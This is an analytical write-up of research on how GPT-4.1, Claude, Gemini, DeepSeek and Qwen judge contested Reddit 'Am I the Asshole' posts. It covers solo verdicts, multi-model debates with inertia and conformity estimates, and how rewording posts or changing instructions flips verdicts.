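The gaps between the models would probably be smaller on ordinary posts. A lenient judge and a strict one will usually agree when a narrator has obviously behaved well or badly, and this selection left out many of the posts on which commenters agreed. GPT-4.1 and Gemini differ by 49 points in how often they blamed the narrator on these posts. If they had blamed the narrator equally often on all the other posts that Sachdeva and van Nuenen originally collected, the gap over the whole collection would be about 15 points. The real gap is probably between 15 and 49 points, since the models presumably also differ on some of the less divided posts.

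### Opening verdicts under the debate instructions

Each model looks very steady in the solo runs, but those runs all used the same instructions. The opening verdicts of the debates show how each model judged the same posts under different instructions. The two models in a debate gave their first verdicts simultaneously, so neither could have been responding to anything the other wrote. The debate ended if they agreed.

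Each model had two different partners, so it has two sets of opening verdicts. The last column shows how often an opening verdict matched the same model's solo verdict on the same post, averaged over the three solo runs. All figures are percentages.

| Model (debate partner) | NTA | YTA | NAH | ESH | INFO | Narrator-blaming rate | Match with own solo verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (Claude) | 78.8 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 0.3 | 12.6 | 85 |
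| GPT-4.1 (Gemini) | 84.9 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 9.7 | 87 |
| Claude (GPT-4.1) | 55.6 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 21.4 | 0.1 | 32.8 | 77 |
| Claude (Gemini) | 55.4 | 15.1 | 8.3 | 21.0 | 0.2 | 36.1 | 72 |
| Gemini (Claude) | 51.9 | 33.1 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 40.5 | 54 |
| Gemini (GPT-4.1) | 50.9 | 35.2 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 41.5 | 53 |

Gemini's NTA share nearly doubled, from 27% to about 51%, while its ESH share fell from 25% to about 7%. Its narrator-blaming rate dropped from 64% to about 41%. That is still the highest of the three, but only 4 to 9 points above Claude's, compared with 30 points when the models judged alone. From the opening verdicts alone, Claude and Gemini appear about equally willing to blame the narrator, with Claude more inclined to blame the other party as well.

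Under the debate instructions, Gemini blamed just one party much more often. ESH and NAH, the verdicts that treat both sides alike, together fell from 34% of posts to about 13%. The additional one-sided verdicts mostly favored the narrator, but the share of YTA verdicts fell only slightly, so it would be a little misleading to say that Gemini became more lenient.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen conclude that Gemini is more sensitive than the other two models to the debate-oriented prompt and the framing of the interaction. That seems right for these three models, but several parts of the prompt changed at once, so it is unclear which of them Gemini was responding to. The debate instructions call the model an agent rather than a tool, give it a number and mention another agent. They make finding the correct verdict the first priority and describe consensus as desirable. They also allow two paragraphs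 of explanation instead of one, and ask for ordinary text where the solo instructions ask for a structured data format.

The debate instructions also shorten two of the definitions. They leave out the solo instructions' statements that both people should be held responsible (ESH) and that everyone's actions were justified (NAH). Gemini gave these two verdicts much less often under the debate instructions, so the shorter definitions, rather than the prospect of a debate, could explain part of the shift. But they can't be a general explanation, because Claude read the same shorter definitions and answered ESH slightly more often than before. A simple way to settle this would be to run the solo instructions with the shorter definitions.

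Gemini's verdict differed from its solo verdict on about 46% of posts. The change in its overall verdict shares means that at least 26% of posts had to get a different verdict. The changes on the remaining 20% cancelled out in the totals. Some of this must be ordinary variation between two runs of any model, but we can't say how much because the paper's tables compare the solo runs only by their verdict shares, not post by post.

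GPT-4.1 is much more consistent than Claude in the last column mostly because it answers NTA so often. A model that gives the same verdict on three-quarters of posts will often match its earlier verdicts by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be calculated from the shares in the two tables. It is about 0.61 for GPT-4.1's match with its own solo verdicts, between 0.56 and 0.65 for Claude's, and only about 0.35 for Gemini's. By this measure, GPT-4.1 and Claude matched their solo verdicts about equally well under the new instructions, and Gemini did much worse.

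In the table, GPT-4.1 opened with NTA on 79% of posts when its partner was Claude and on 85% when its partner was Gemini. The partner's identity cannot explain this difference, because the instructions do not name the partner and GPT-4.1 had not yet received any of its output. Yet the gap is more than three times as wide as the largest gap between GPT-4.1's solo runs. It may have come from whether the instructions introduced the model as Agent 1 or Agent 2, or from some other difference in the set-up. Whatever the cause, a shift of five or six points between conditions in this study is not strong evidence of anything, but Gemini's 24-point shift in NTA is much larger.

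### Agreement on individual posts

Each debate ended as soon as the two models agreed, so the share that ended in the first round is also the raw agreement between their opening verdicts. Chance agreement and kappa in this table are calculated using the verdict shares above.

| Pair | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 47% | 0.36 |
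| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | 36% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | 45% | 0.15 |

Gemini's raw agreement with Claude was almost the same as with GPT-4.1, but its kappa with Claude was considerably higher. GPT-4.1 answered NTA so often that it would have matched many of Gemini's NTA verdicts by chance. Gemini and Claude would have matched less often by chance, so their judgments of individual posts were more alike than the raw agreement suggests.

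Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed more than any other pair, with a kappa of 0.36, but Gemini's agreement with its own solo verdicts was almost as high, at 0.35, when its instructions changed. New instructions therefore changed Gemini's verdicts on individual posts about as much as switching between Claude and GPT-4.1 did under one set of instructions. This makes it hard to describe Gemini's view of a particular post without also saying how it was prompted.

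These figures also overstate how often GPT-4.1 and Gemini agreed when judging alone. In the solo runs, GPT-4.1 answered NTA on an average of 76% of posts and Gemini on 27%, so both can have answered NTA on at most 27%. Adding the largest possible overlap for each of the other verdicts puts their maximum raw agreement at about 50%. Under the debate instructions, they agreed on 53.6% of posts before exchanging any messages, because Gemini had shifted toward NTA.

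Sachdeva and van Nuenen used Reddit comments to choose the posts but don't report how often the models agreed with Reddit on them, so we don't know whether GPT-4.1's narrator-blaming rate of 15% or Gemini's 64% was closer to the commenters' view. A single Reddit verdict would be a poor standard for such posts. In the earlier example of a thread with 40% NTA, 30% YTA, 20% ESH and 10% NAH, the most popular verdict matches only 40% of the comments, and two commenters drawn at random would agree just 30% of the time. If many threads were that divided, the models agreed with each other more often than the commenters did. A better test would compare each model's verdicts with the full spread of comments on each post, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen had already calculated to select the posts.

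### DeepSeek-V3.2

The paper also includes debates between each of the three models and DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with DeepSeek-V3.2's step-by-step reasoning turned off. The verdicts in these debates are the most favourable to narrators in the study, with 91% NTA, about 3% YTA, 4% NAH and under 2% ESH. The narrator-blaming rate is between 4% and 5%, less than half of GPT-4.1's under the same kind of instructions.

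The table doesn't specify whether these figures are for DeepSeek's opening verdicts or the verdicts at the end of the debates. Opening verdicts are more likely, because the shares are almost identical for all three partners, and final verdicts would probably have varied with the partner. If so, DeepSeek cleared nearly every narrator on posts selected because commenters disagreed about them.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen give solo runs only for the other three models, so DeepSeek's 91% should be compared with their opening verdicts, not their solo ones. GPT-4.1 and Claude gave broadly similar shares under both sets of instructions, but Gemini's NTA share differed by 24 points. Without a solo run, there is no way to tell whether DeepSeek's share would stay similar or change as Gemini's did.

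## How firmly each model holds its verdict against another model

In the debates, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the 1,000 contested posts again, but could now read and answer what another model had written. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used two formats. In the simultaneous format, which produced the opening verdicts compared earlier, two models that disagreed read each other's answers and then wrote again at the same time. In the turn-based format, the second model read the first model's verdict and explanation before writing, and the order stayed the same in later rounds. Debates in both formats ended when the verdicts matched or after four rounds.

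The instructions for the two formats are nearly identical, and both warn against switching to an incorrect verdict just to reach consensus. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once. A second run could easily change the outcome for a single post, but the totals over 1,000 posts should be fairly stable.

### Answering at the same time

GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict in simultaneous debate, doing so 3.1% of the time against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini. The rates for Claude and Gemini ranged from 28% to 41%. These are probably percentages of the chances to revise (every round after the first), not of debates.

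The table shows how the simultaneous debates ended, as percentages of all posts.

| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Agreed in rounds 2 to 4 | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1 | 24.5 | 9.4 |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0 | 35.5 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6 | 29.0 | 17.4 |

Most of the early disagreements ended in agreement. Since GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict, its partner must have made most of the changes, and the final share of each verdict in its debates was close to GPT-4.1's own. When Claude debated Gemini, the final shares of YTA and ESH were closer to Claude's than to Gemini's.

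Claude and Gemini also changed their verdicts in different ways. Claude went from ESH to NTA in about 27% of its debates with GPT-4.1 that began in disagreement. Both verdicts blame the other party, so Claude only withdrew its blame of the narrator. In such debates with GPT-4.1, Gemini most often went from YTA to NTA (about 33%), which moved all the blame from the narrator to the other party. Against Claude, Gemini most often went from YTA to ESH, so it still blamed the narrator but now blamed the other party too.

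Some of these changes might have happened without a partner. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o and looked at the questions on which the copies disagreed. When they asked each copy to reconsider without showing it any other answer, 37% of the answers changed. Of the answers that didn't change, 29% switched to another copy's answer once the model could see what the others had chosen. The share that changed without outside input ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

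The AITA debates have no such control, so we can't tell how much of Claude's and Gemini's verdict changes came from their partner's arguments and how much from answering again. GPT-4.1's result is easier to interpret because it rarely changed its verdict.

### Answering in turn

GPT-4.1 was much more likely than Claude to agree with the opening verdict when it spoke second. Nearly 90% of debates ended in first-round agreement when Claude opened and GPT-4.1 replied, compared with only about 40% when GPT-4.1 opened and Claude replied. Gemini, like GPT-4.1, agreed with either opening speaker about 90% of the time.

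The simultaneous debates provide a rough baseline for these figures. When neither model could see the other's verdict, Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed on 66% of posts and disagreed on 34%. If agreement rose to 90% when GPT-4.1 spoke second, about 70% of those disagreements disappeared.

Claude's 40% is well below the same baseline, so Claude apparently disagreed with GPT-4.1 more often after reading its verdict than without seeing it. A complete argument for one verdict may give Claude something specific to object to, but the debates don't test this.

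Other models also tend to follow the first speaker. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) put one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one in turn-based debates about multiple-choice reasoning questions. It looked at questions that the two sides had answered differently on their own and where the debate settled on one of those answers. The stronger model's answer won 80% of the time when that model spoke first and 59% when it spoke last. The study tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral AI, so it can't show whether an Anthropic model would resist the first speaker on such questions too.

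Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran turn-based debates with all three models, and the models reached consensus on nearly every post. Claude's place in the speaking order again strongly affected the results. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, over 70% of debates ended in NTA, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. GPT-4.1 also changed its verdict more often when it spoke directly after Claude.

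In one three-way debate, the narrator refuses to go to Disneyland in Florida with his girlfriend, who calls the trip a dealbreaker. Gemini opened with NTA, calling the girlfriend's ultimatum unreasonable. Claude answered NAH on the grounds that the two simply wanted different things, and GPT-4.1 agreed with Claude. Claude and GPT-4.1 kept their verdicts, while Gemini moved to ESH in the third round and NAH in the fourth.

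Gemini's intermediate verdict of ESH is odd. Gemini had just conceded that the girlfriend was entitled to her own priorities, which is a reason to blame her less, but it still blamed her and now also blamed the narrator for not looking harder for a compromise. This brought Gemini closer to the other models in treating both people alike, but moved its verdict on the narrator further from theirs.

### Measuring inertia and conformity

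To separate a model's attachment to its own verdict from the pull of other models, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a multinomial logistic model, a standard statistical method for choices with several possible outcomes. It gives each verdict a score:

score = baseline preference + dilemma effect + inertia + earlier-round conformity + same-round conformity

- The baseline preference is the debating model's general leaning toward that verdict, such as GPT-4.1's leaning toward NTA.
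- The dilemma effect reflects how strongly the post itself invites the verdict, whichever model is judging.
- Inertia raises the score only if the debating model gave the same verdict in the previous round.
- Earlier-round conformity adds a fixed amount for each time another model gave the verdict in the previous round.
- Same-round conformity does the same for each model that has already given the verdict in the current round. It is always zero in simultaneous debate.

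The probability of a verdict is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all five verdicts' scores. Adding to one verdict's score therefore multiplies its odds, which are its probability divided by that of any other verdict. The table gives these multipliers, called odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.

| Model | Inertia | Earlier-round conformity | Same-round conformity |
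|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.3 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 1.0 | 5.21 |

The first version of the paper has slightly different estimates, such as 8.27 for GPT-4.1's inertia and 8.68 for its same-round conformity, but the pattern is the same.

Suppose a verdict would otherwise have a 20% chance. Its odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. If GPT-4.1 gave that verdict in the previous round, the odds become 0.25 × 8.31, or about 2.08, a chance of 2.08/3.08, or about 68%. The same calculation gives 52% for Claude and 41% for Gemini.

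If the debating model has not yet given a verdict but its partner has just given this one, the chance rises from 20% to about 70% for GPT-4.1 and 57% for Gemini, and stays at about 20% for Claude. For GPT-4.1, reading a partner's verdict first has about as much effect as having given the verdict itself.

*Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation* describes GPT as two to three times more resistant to change than the other models. That matches the ratios between the inertia estimates, but the observed rates of change differ by a factor of at least nine. GPT-4.1's strong preference for NTA probably explains part of the gap. If a model already has an 80% chance of giving NTA, an odds ratio of 8.31 raises its chance of repeating that verdict to 97%. GPT-4.1 would keep many of its verdicts even with much less inertia, because it starts with the verdict it nearly always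 prefers.

The estimates also depend on the other terms in the equation. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen added terms for the interaction between inertia and conformity, the fit improved and the odds ratios for inertia fell to about 6.4 for GPT-4.1, 2.4 for Claude and 1.9 for Gemini, leaving their order unchanged. Claude's odds ratio for same-round conformity became about 0.8, so a partner's verdict made Claude slightly less likely to give the same verdict, unless Claude had already given it in the previous round. This is consistent with the low agreement when Claude replied to GPT-4.1.

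### Values in the explanations

The models also gave different kinds of reasons. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. GPT-4.1 emphasized personal autonomy, boundaries and honest communication more than its debate partners did, while Claude and Gemini put more emphasis on empathy and constructive dialogue.

The difference was fairly small for empathy, at least. "Empathy and understanding" appeared in 30% of Claude's messages and 26% of GPT-4.1's in their debates with each other. In the debates between Gemini and GPT-4.1, the figures were 31% for Gemini and 24% for GPT-4.1.

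The values in two models' explanations overlapped more when the models agreed on a verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured overlap by dividing the number of values that two explanations shared by the number of distinct values across both, so 1 means identical lists and 0 means no shared values. The overlap averaged between 0.42 and 0.48 when the models agreed and between 0.27 and 0.32 when they did not. When Claude and Gemini first disagreed but later reached consensus, their overlap rose from 0.27 to 0.43, compared with a rise from 0.27 to 0.31 when they never reached consensus.

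When a model changes its verdict, Sachdeva and van Nuenen treat the values it adopts from its partner as a sign of which values are most convincing. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's values about personal liberty, while GPT-4.1 most often adopted empathy and understanding. But the models again stated each verdict before explaining it, so a model that has just switched may repeat its partner's reasons without having been persuaded by them.

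More direct evidence suggests that a model's own written reasons can come too late to affect its answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran debates between copies of three small open models on 2,400 questions, a third of them about values and moral judgment. They took cases where a model had changed its answer and forced it to answer right after reading the other copies' messages, before it wrote any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer already matched the new answer in 65% of cases, compared with 22% when the model had changed its answer without seeing other copies' messages. The gap had the same direction for the other two models but was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B. The other copies' messages did affect the models' answers, and the reasoning in them mattered more than the bare answers.

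The labels have weaknesses too. The 48 values come from a longer list that Anthropic derived from conversations with Claude, so they may capture Claude's reasoning better than GPT-4.1's or Gemini's. One author labelled 100 explanations by hand, and these labels had an average overlap of 0.53 with the automatic ones from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two lists of five values score 0.43 if they share three and 0.67 if they share four, so the human and automatic labels typically differed on one or two values out of five. When Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same explanations again, the overlap with its first labels was 0.64. Labelling with GPT-5 instead gave the same link between shared values and shared verdicts, which makes that result more credible.

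### Different instructions and other models

Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested whether changing the instructions could make the models more flexible. The "balanced" version gave consensus and a correct answer equal importance, and allowed a model to change its verdict for the sake of consensus if this seemed reasonable. Under these instructions, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in simultaneous debate about five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini, which would put its rates at roughly 15% and 11%. It still changed its verdict less often than its partners did. So some of its firmness under the original instructions came from being told to put correctness first, but probably not all of it.

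The effect of more flexibility on agreement varied by pair. Consensus between GPT-4.1 and Gemini rose from 83% to 93% of posts, but between Claude and GPT-4.1 it rose only from 91% to 94%. For Claude and Gemini it changed by about one point, and versions of the paper differ on whether it rose or fell. In simultaneous debate, two flexible models can each adopt the other's verdict in the same round and still disagree. An "adversarial" version of the instructions had a clearer effect, raising the share of debates without consensus for all three pairs, from 9% to 18% for Claude and GPT-4.1.

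In another test, Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to emphasise empathy and understanding. The share of GPT-4.1's messages that invoked this value rose from 26% to 49% against Claude and from 24% to 48% against Gemini. The paper lists these as increases of 47% and 49% because it divides by the later figure. Dividing by the earlier figure gives increases of about 88% and 95%. When both models in a debate had this instruction, GPT-4.1 invoked empathy more often than either partner, so its lower use of the value in the original debates was easy to reverse.

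Xu and colleagues got a similar result for influence. When they told the stronger model, which spoke last, to be less agreeable, its share of wins in disagreements rose by about 10 points. When they told it to be more agreeable, its share fell by about 11 points.

The AITA study also includes simultaneous debates pairing the three main models with DeepSeek-V3.2 and with the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The statistical model covers only the three main models, so it gives no inertia or conformity estimates for DeepSeek or Llama. DeepSeek's verdict shares still limit how often it can have disagreed with each partner. If its 91% NTA share refers to opening verdicts, and its partners opened much as they did in their other debates, it agreed with GPT-4.1 immediately on at least 70% of posts and with Gemini on at most about 60%. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 would then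 have had relatively few disagreements to debate, so a high consensus rate between them would be little evidence of how firmly either one holds its verdicts.

### Conviction or an effect of the format?

How firmly GPT-4.1 held its verdict depended on whether it had already given one before reading Claude's. In simultaneous debate, it gave a verdict, read an opposing argument, and nearly always repeated its verdict. When it read Claude's verdict first, it usually didn't hold to the verdict it would have given on its own. The posts and the possible verdicts were the same in both formats, and GPT-4.1 could read Claude's argument in both. A settled view of a post should survive either format, so GPT-4.1's persistence in simultaneous debate doesn't show that it had one.

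Both results are consistent with GPT-4.1 tending to stay with the first verdict in the conversation, whether its own or its partner's. Its same-round conformity (9.20) is much higher than its earlier-round conformity (1.3). However, most debates in which it replied to Claude ended in the first round, so much of the evidence for the higher figure comes from replies made before GPT-4.1 had given a verdict. The gap may therefore depend less on whether the partner's verdict came in the same round than on whether GPT-4.1 had already given its own.

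Research on other tasks suggests that an answer's influence on a model depends on whether the answer is credited to that model or to another. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to its earlier answer when that answer was visible and labelled as its own. This tendency disappeared when the label credited the answer to another model. The model then changed its answer in 33% of cases with the earlier answer visible and 31% with it hidden. Batra and colleagues likewise found that the same text influenced a model substantially differently when they credited it to that model than when they credited it to another.

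These findings support the idea that GPT-4.1 sticks to a verdict partly because it gave that verdict itself. They don't explain why it follows Claude so readily when it speaks second, since seeing another model's answer had no comparable effect in the 2025 experiment. The format alone can't explain the results either, because Claude responded in nearly the opposite way to the same two formats. It often changed a verdict it had already given, but reading GPT-4.1's verdict first did not make it more likely to agree.

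One test would be to swap the labels after the first round of a simultaneous debate, so that GPT-4.1 is shown Claude's verdict and explanation labeled as its own, and its own labeled as Claude's. If GPT-4.1 then defended Claude's verdict, its firmness would depend mainly on the label. If it returned to its original verdict, that would be much better evidence that it had a stable view of the post.

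## How far verdicts depend on wording and instructions

In the debates, the posts stayed the same and only the messages between models varied. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva instead tested models without debate and varied the posts and the instructions. They had AITA posts rewritten in eleven ways that should leave the conflict intact, and tried three other ways of asking for a verdict. They measured the flip rate, the share of verdicts that changed.

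The study used 2,939 posts from January to March 2025. The 1,000 contested posts came from the same three months and met the same minimum length, so the two sets probably overlap heavily and don't count as independent samples. The judges were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the altered posts but did not judge them, because a model may favour its own writing.

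### Agreement on the unaltered posts

Pairs of models gave the same verdict on 63.4% to 77.3% of the original posts, with kappas from 0.32 to 0.62. Qwen agreed least with the others, with kappas of 0.32 to 0.44. Claude and GPT-4.1 must therefore have had a higher kappa here than their 0.36 on the contested posts, which makes sense because this sample is more ordinary.

Each model judged every original post three times. The three verdicts were not all the same on 3.9% of posts for GPT-4.1, 6.2% for Claude, 9.8% for Qwen and 13.4% for DeepSeek. Different models disagreed on 23% to 37% of posts, so chance variation again explains only a small part of the disagreement between models.

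Across the four models, 55.6% of verdicts were NTA. The paper doesn't report the shares for each model, so it doesn't directly show which one blamed narrators most. Its main evidence about individual models is how easily their verdicts changed.

### Altered posts

Three of the eleven rewrites were surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. Two changed what the paper calls the point of view. The other six added a persuasive cue, such as a statement that the narrator's friends disapproved.

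The table shows each model's flip rate, measured against its most common verdict in three runs on the original post. The first column repeats the share of original posts on which those three runs disagreed.

| Model | Disagreed with itself | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
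| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the surface flips as largely noise, since the 7.5% flip rate lies within the range of the models' self-disagreement. But the two columns aren't directly comparable, because a post counts as self-disagreement if any of three runs differs, while a flip compares one new answer with the majority. If a model wavers between two verdicts, chance alone will produce flips between a third and two-thirds as often as self-disagreement. For GPT-4.1, chance would flip 1% to 3% of posts, which is less than its measured rate, so surface edits did change some of its verdicts. For DeepSeek, chance would flip 4% to 9%, which could account for its entire 8.2%.

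Some of the surface edits may also have changed morally relevant details. One removed the narrator's height and weight from a post about body image. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict, but one reviewer found unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8. Their level of agreement implies that they both flagged only one of the same rewrites, so it is unclear how many rewrites contained unintended changes.

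### Was it the point of view?

The third-person rewrite, which calls the narrator "the main person" and tells the story in neutral language, flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The first-person rewrite, which keeps the narrator telling the story but removes the forum's slang and ends with a question such as "Am I at fault?", flipped 21.3%. The original posts were already in the first person, so this rewrite had most of the same effect without changing the point of view.

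The prompts in the paper's appendix show that both rewrites also came with new instructions, which replaced YTA, NTA and the other labels with labels about fault and shortened their definitions. The surface edits and persuasive cues kept the forum's labels. The 24.3% therefore combines the effects of the rewriting and the new labels, which the experiment can't separate. Testing the original posts with the new labels would have separated them.

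Under both rewrites, verdicts moved from NTA and YTA towards ESH and NAH. Dropping the word "asshole" might explain the extra ESH verdicts, since it is easier to say two people were both at fault than to call them both assholes. It doesn't explain the extra NAH verdicts, which blame neither person.

*What Did They Mean?* (2026) compared 36 first-person and 36 third-person prompts about ambiguous social situations. The responses aligned with the narrator's account in 13 of the first-person cases and 7 of the third-person ones. This difference is what one would expect if models favour whoever is speaking, but in samples this small it could easily be chance.

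### Flips that change the answer for the narrator

Across all eleven rewrites, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was at fault (for example, from YTA to NTA, but not from YTA to ESH). The share was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen, a difference van Nuenen and Sachdeva connect with Qwen's rare use of ESH and NAH. A model that seldom uses those two verdicts will tend to flip between YTA and NTA.

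Averaged over the eleven rewrites, the two models flipped similar shares of their verdicts, about 12% for GPT-4.1 and 13% for Qwen. But multiplying these rates by the shares above shows that GPT-4.1 changed its answer about the narrator on only roughly 3% of rewritten posts, compared with roughly 10% for Qwen.

### Persuasive cues and the caffeine post

Three of the persuasive cues should count against the narrator: expressing guilt, reporting that other people disapproved, and admitting to having done this sort of thing before. The other three should count in the narrator's favor: claiming to have done nothing wrong, reporting that other people approved, and saying that the other party often behaved this way.

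Each of the four models changed its verdict on 10% to 12% of these posts, only about three percentage points more than with surface edits. Reported disapproval caused the largest shift, raising the share of YTA verdicts by 4.3 points. It's debatable whether models should ignore such cues. A friend's opinion is weak evidence, but an admission of repeated bad behaviour is new information about the narrator.

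Cues that should have favoured the narrator slightly increased blame overall. Of the verdict flips that changed whether the narrator was at fault, 1,404 went towards blame and 938 away from it. Self-justification showed this effect most clearly, raising the YTA share by 1.9 percentage points.

The paper illustrates this with a post about a man whose girlfriend gets severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. When she asks him to make her a cup of Earl Grey, he asks whether she is sure and tries to talk her out of it, and she feels judged. Three of the four models first answered NAH and one answered NTA. The rewrite replaced his closing question about whether he is the asshole with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." All three NAH verdicts then changed to YTA. Claude's explanation called him paternalistic, and Qwen's called him judgmental and unsupportive.

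Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as a reason for suspicion. That may be right, but the edit both added a claim of innocence and removed the narrator's doubt about his own behaviour. In another of their examples, the same kind of edit deleted a narrator's statement that he or she felt bad for "blowing up". It is reasonable to consider remorse when judging someone, so the models may have been reacting to its absence. Either way, the result fits poorly with the idea that these models simply agree with whatever the narrator seems to want. Testing that idea properly requires posts where the narrator was in the wrong, or both sides' accounts of one conflict.

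### Why ESH and NAH flip so often

The flip rate varied widely with the original verdict. In the paper's main figures, 54.0% of NAH verdicts flipped across the rewrites, compared with 50.6% of ESH, 29.8% of YTA and 8.9% of NTA verdicts.

In its discussion of the caffeine post, the paper gives NAH a flip rate of 30.2% instead of 54.0%. The rates by verdict are also too high to fit the overall flip rate of 12.4%. If 55.6% of verdicts were NTA and 8.9% of those flipped, they contribute about 5 percentage points to the overall rate. If nearly all the rest flipped at least 29.8% of the time, they add about 13 more, for a total of about 18%. Some of the rates by verdict must therefore be too high or describe a different set of judgements. Their order is probably still right, since even the lower figure for NAH is more than three times the figure for NTA.

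The definitions of the verdicts don't explain the difference, because changing one's mind about whether one person is at fault turns any verdict into one of two others. NTA becomes either ESH or NAH, and ESH becomes either NTA or YTA.

A better explanation is that models use ESH and NAH on closer cases. When the other party has plainly behaved badly and the narrator has not, adding a sentence about the weather won't change much. The caffeine post has no obvious offender, so a small change in how the narrator comes across can decide the verdict. Repeated sampling supports this explanation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model for 15 verdicts on each of 200 unaltered posts and found that the posts with the most varied verdicts were also the most likely to flip after a rewrite. The paper reports this correlation as 0.23 to 0.49 in the results but 0.37 to 0.71 in the abstract, and the higher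 range would mean that flips are noticeably easier to predict.

A model's ESH rate could be steady even if its individual ESH verdicts are fragile. Suppose a model answers ESH on 10% of posts, and half of those verdicts change when the posts are reworded. Its ESH rate will stay at 10% if another 5% of all posts change to ESH, which is fewer than 6% of the posts that didn't originally get that verdict. The model would then blame both sides as often as before, but its choice of which conflicts deserve that verdict would often depend on the wording.

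The ESH and NAH rates were steady when GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini judged the contested posts repeatedly under one set of instructions, but less steady when the wording or instructions changed. GPT-4.1's verdicts shifted from NAH towards NTA after the rewrites and DeepSeek's shifted towards ESH, while Gemini's ESH share fell sharply under the debate instructions. A high ESH rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and it would be risky to treat it as part of the model's character without trying several prompts.

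### New instructions for the same posts

For the instruction tests, van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose 1,200 items, 100 original posts and 100 of each kind of rewrite, so that GPT-4.1's first verdicts divided evenly among YTA, NTA, ESH and NAH. The standard instructions call for a verdict followed by an explanation. One alternative reverses the order. Another puts the instructions in the system message, a separate part of the prompt that developers normally use to tell a model how to behave, and leaves only the post in the user's message. The last gives the model the post without any instructions.

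The next table covers the 100 original posts and shows how often each model's verdict differed from its verdict under the standard instructions.

| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in system message | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

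With only 100 posts per model, differences of a few points mean little. The gap between GPT-4.1's 39% and Claude's 11% is too wide to be sampling error, but it has other possible causes.

The way these posts were selected probably inflates GPT-4.1's flip rates throughout the table. Three-quarters of them are posts where GPT-4.1 had answered YTA, ESH or NAH, the verdicts most likely to flip. On the contested posts, it gave those verdicts only about a quarter of the time. The sample therefore overrepresents GPT-4.1's close calls, but not necessarily Claude's. The selection doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 flipped nearly twice as often in the system-message test as in the explanation-first test, because both used the same posts.

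The paper describes the instructions it moved to the system message as identical to the originals, but the version in its appendix has shorter definitions. The ESH definition omits the statement that both people should be held responsible, and the NAH definition omits the statement that nobody needs to be held accountable. The debate instructions had shortened these two definitions in a similar way, and Gemini used both verdicts less under them. In the system-message test, the four models' combined share of NTA and YTA verdicts rose from 71.0% to 78.8%, so ESH and NAH verdicts again became less common. The shorter definitions may well be part of the reason in both studies.

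When the debate instructions replaced the solo ones, Claude's verdicts changed more often than GPT-4.1's, the reverse of the order here. How sensitive a model seems depends on which posts a researcher picks and which part of the instructions changes, so it is too early to call Claude the model least affected by instructions.

Asking for the explanation first, so that the reasons can affect the verdict, changed 22.8% of verdicts. A flip rate of this size isn't evidence that the reasoning caused the changes, because the system-message test changed almost exactly as many verdicts without giving the model a chance to reason first. The combined share of NTA and YTA also fell slightly, to 67.2%, which could mean that writing out the arguments makes a model more likely to blame both sides or neither.

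### Posts without instructions

Removing the instructions altogether produced the largest change, with the YTA share falling from 38.2% to 9.2%. Many of the posts still contained the narrator's question, but the models no longer received a list of verdicts or a request to act as a judge. Many answers offered sympathy and practical advice, and 21.0% contained no clear judgement.

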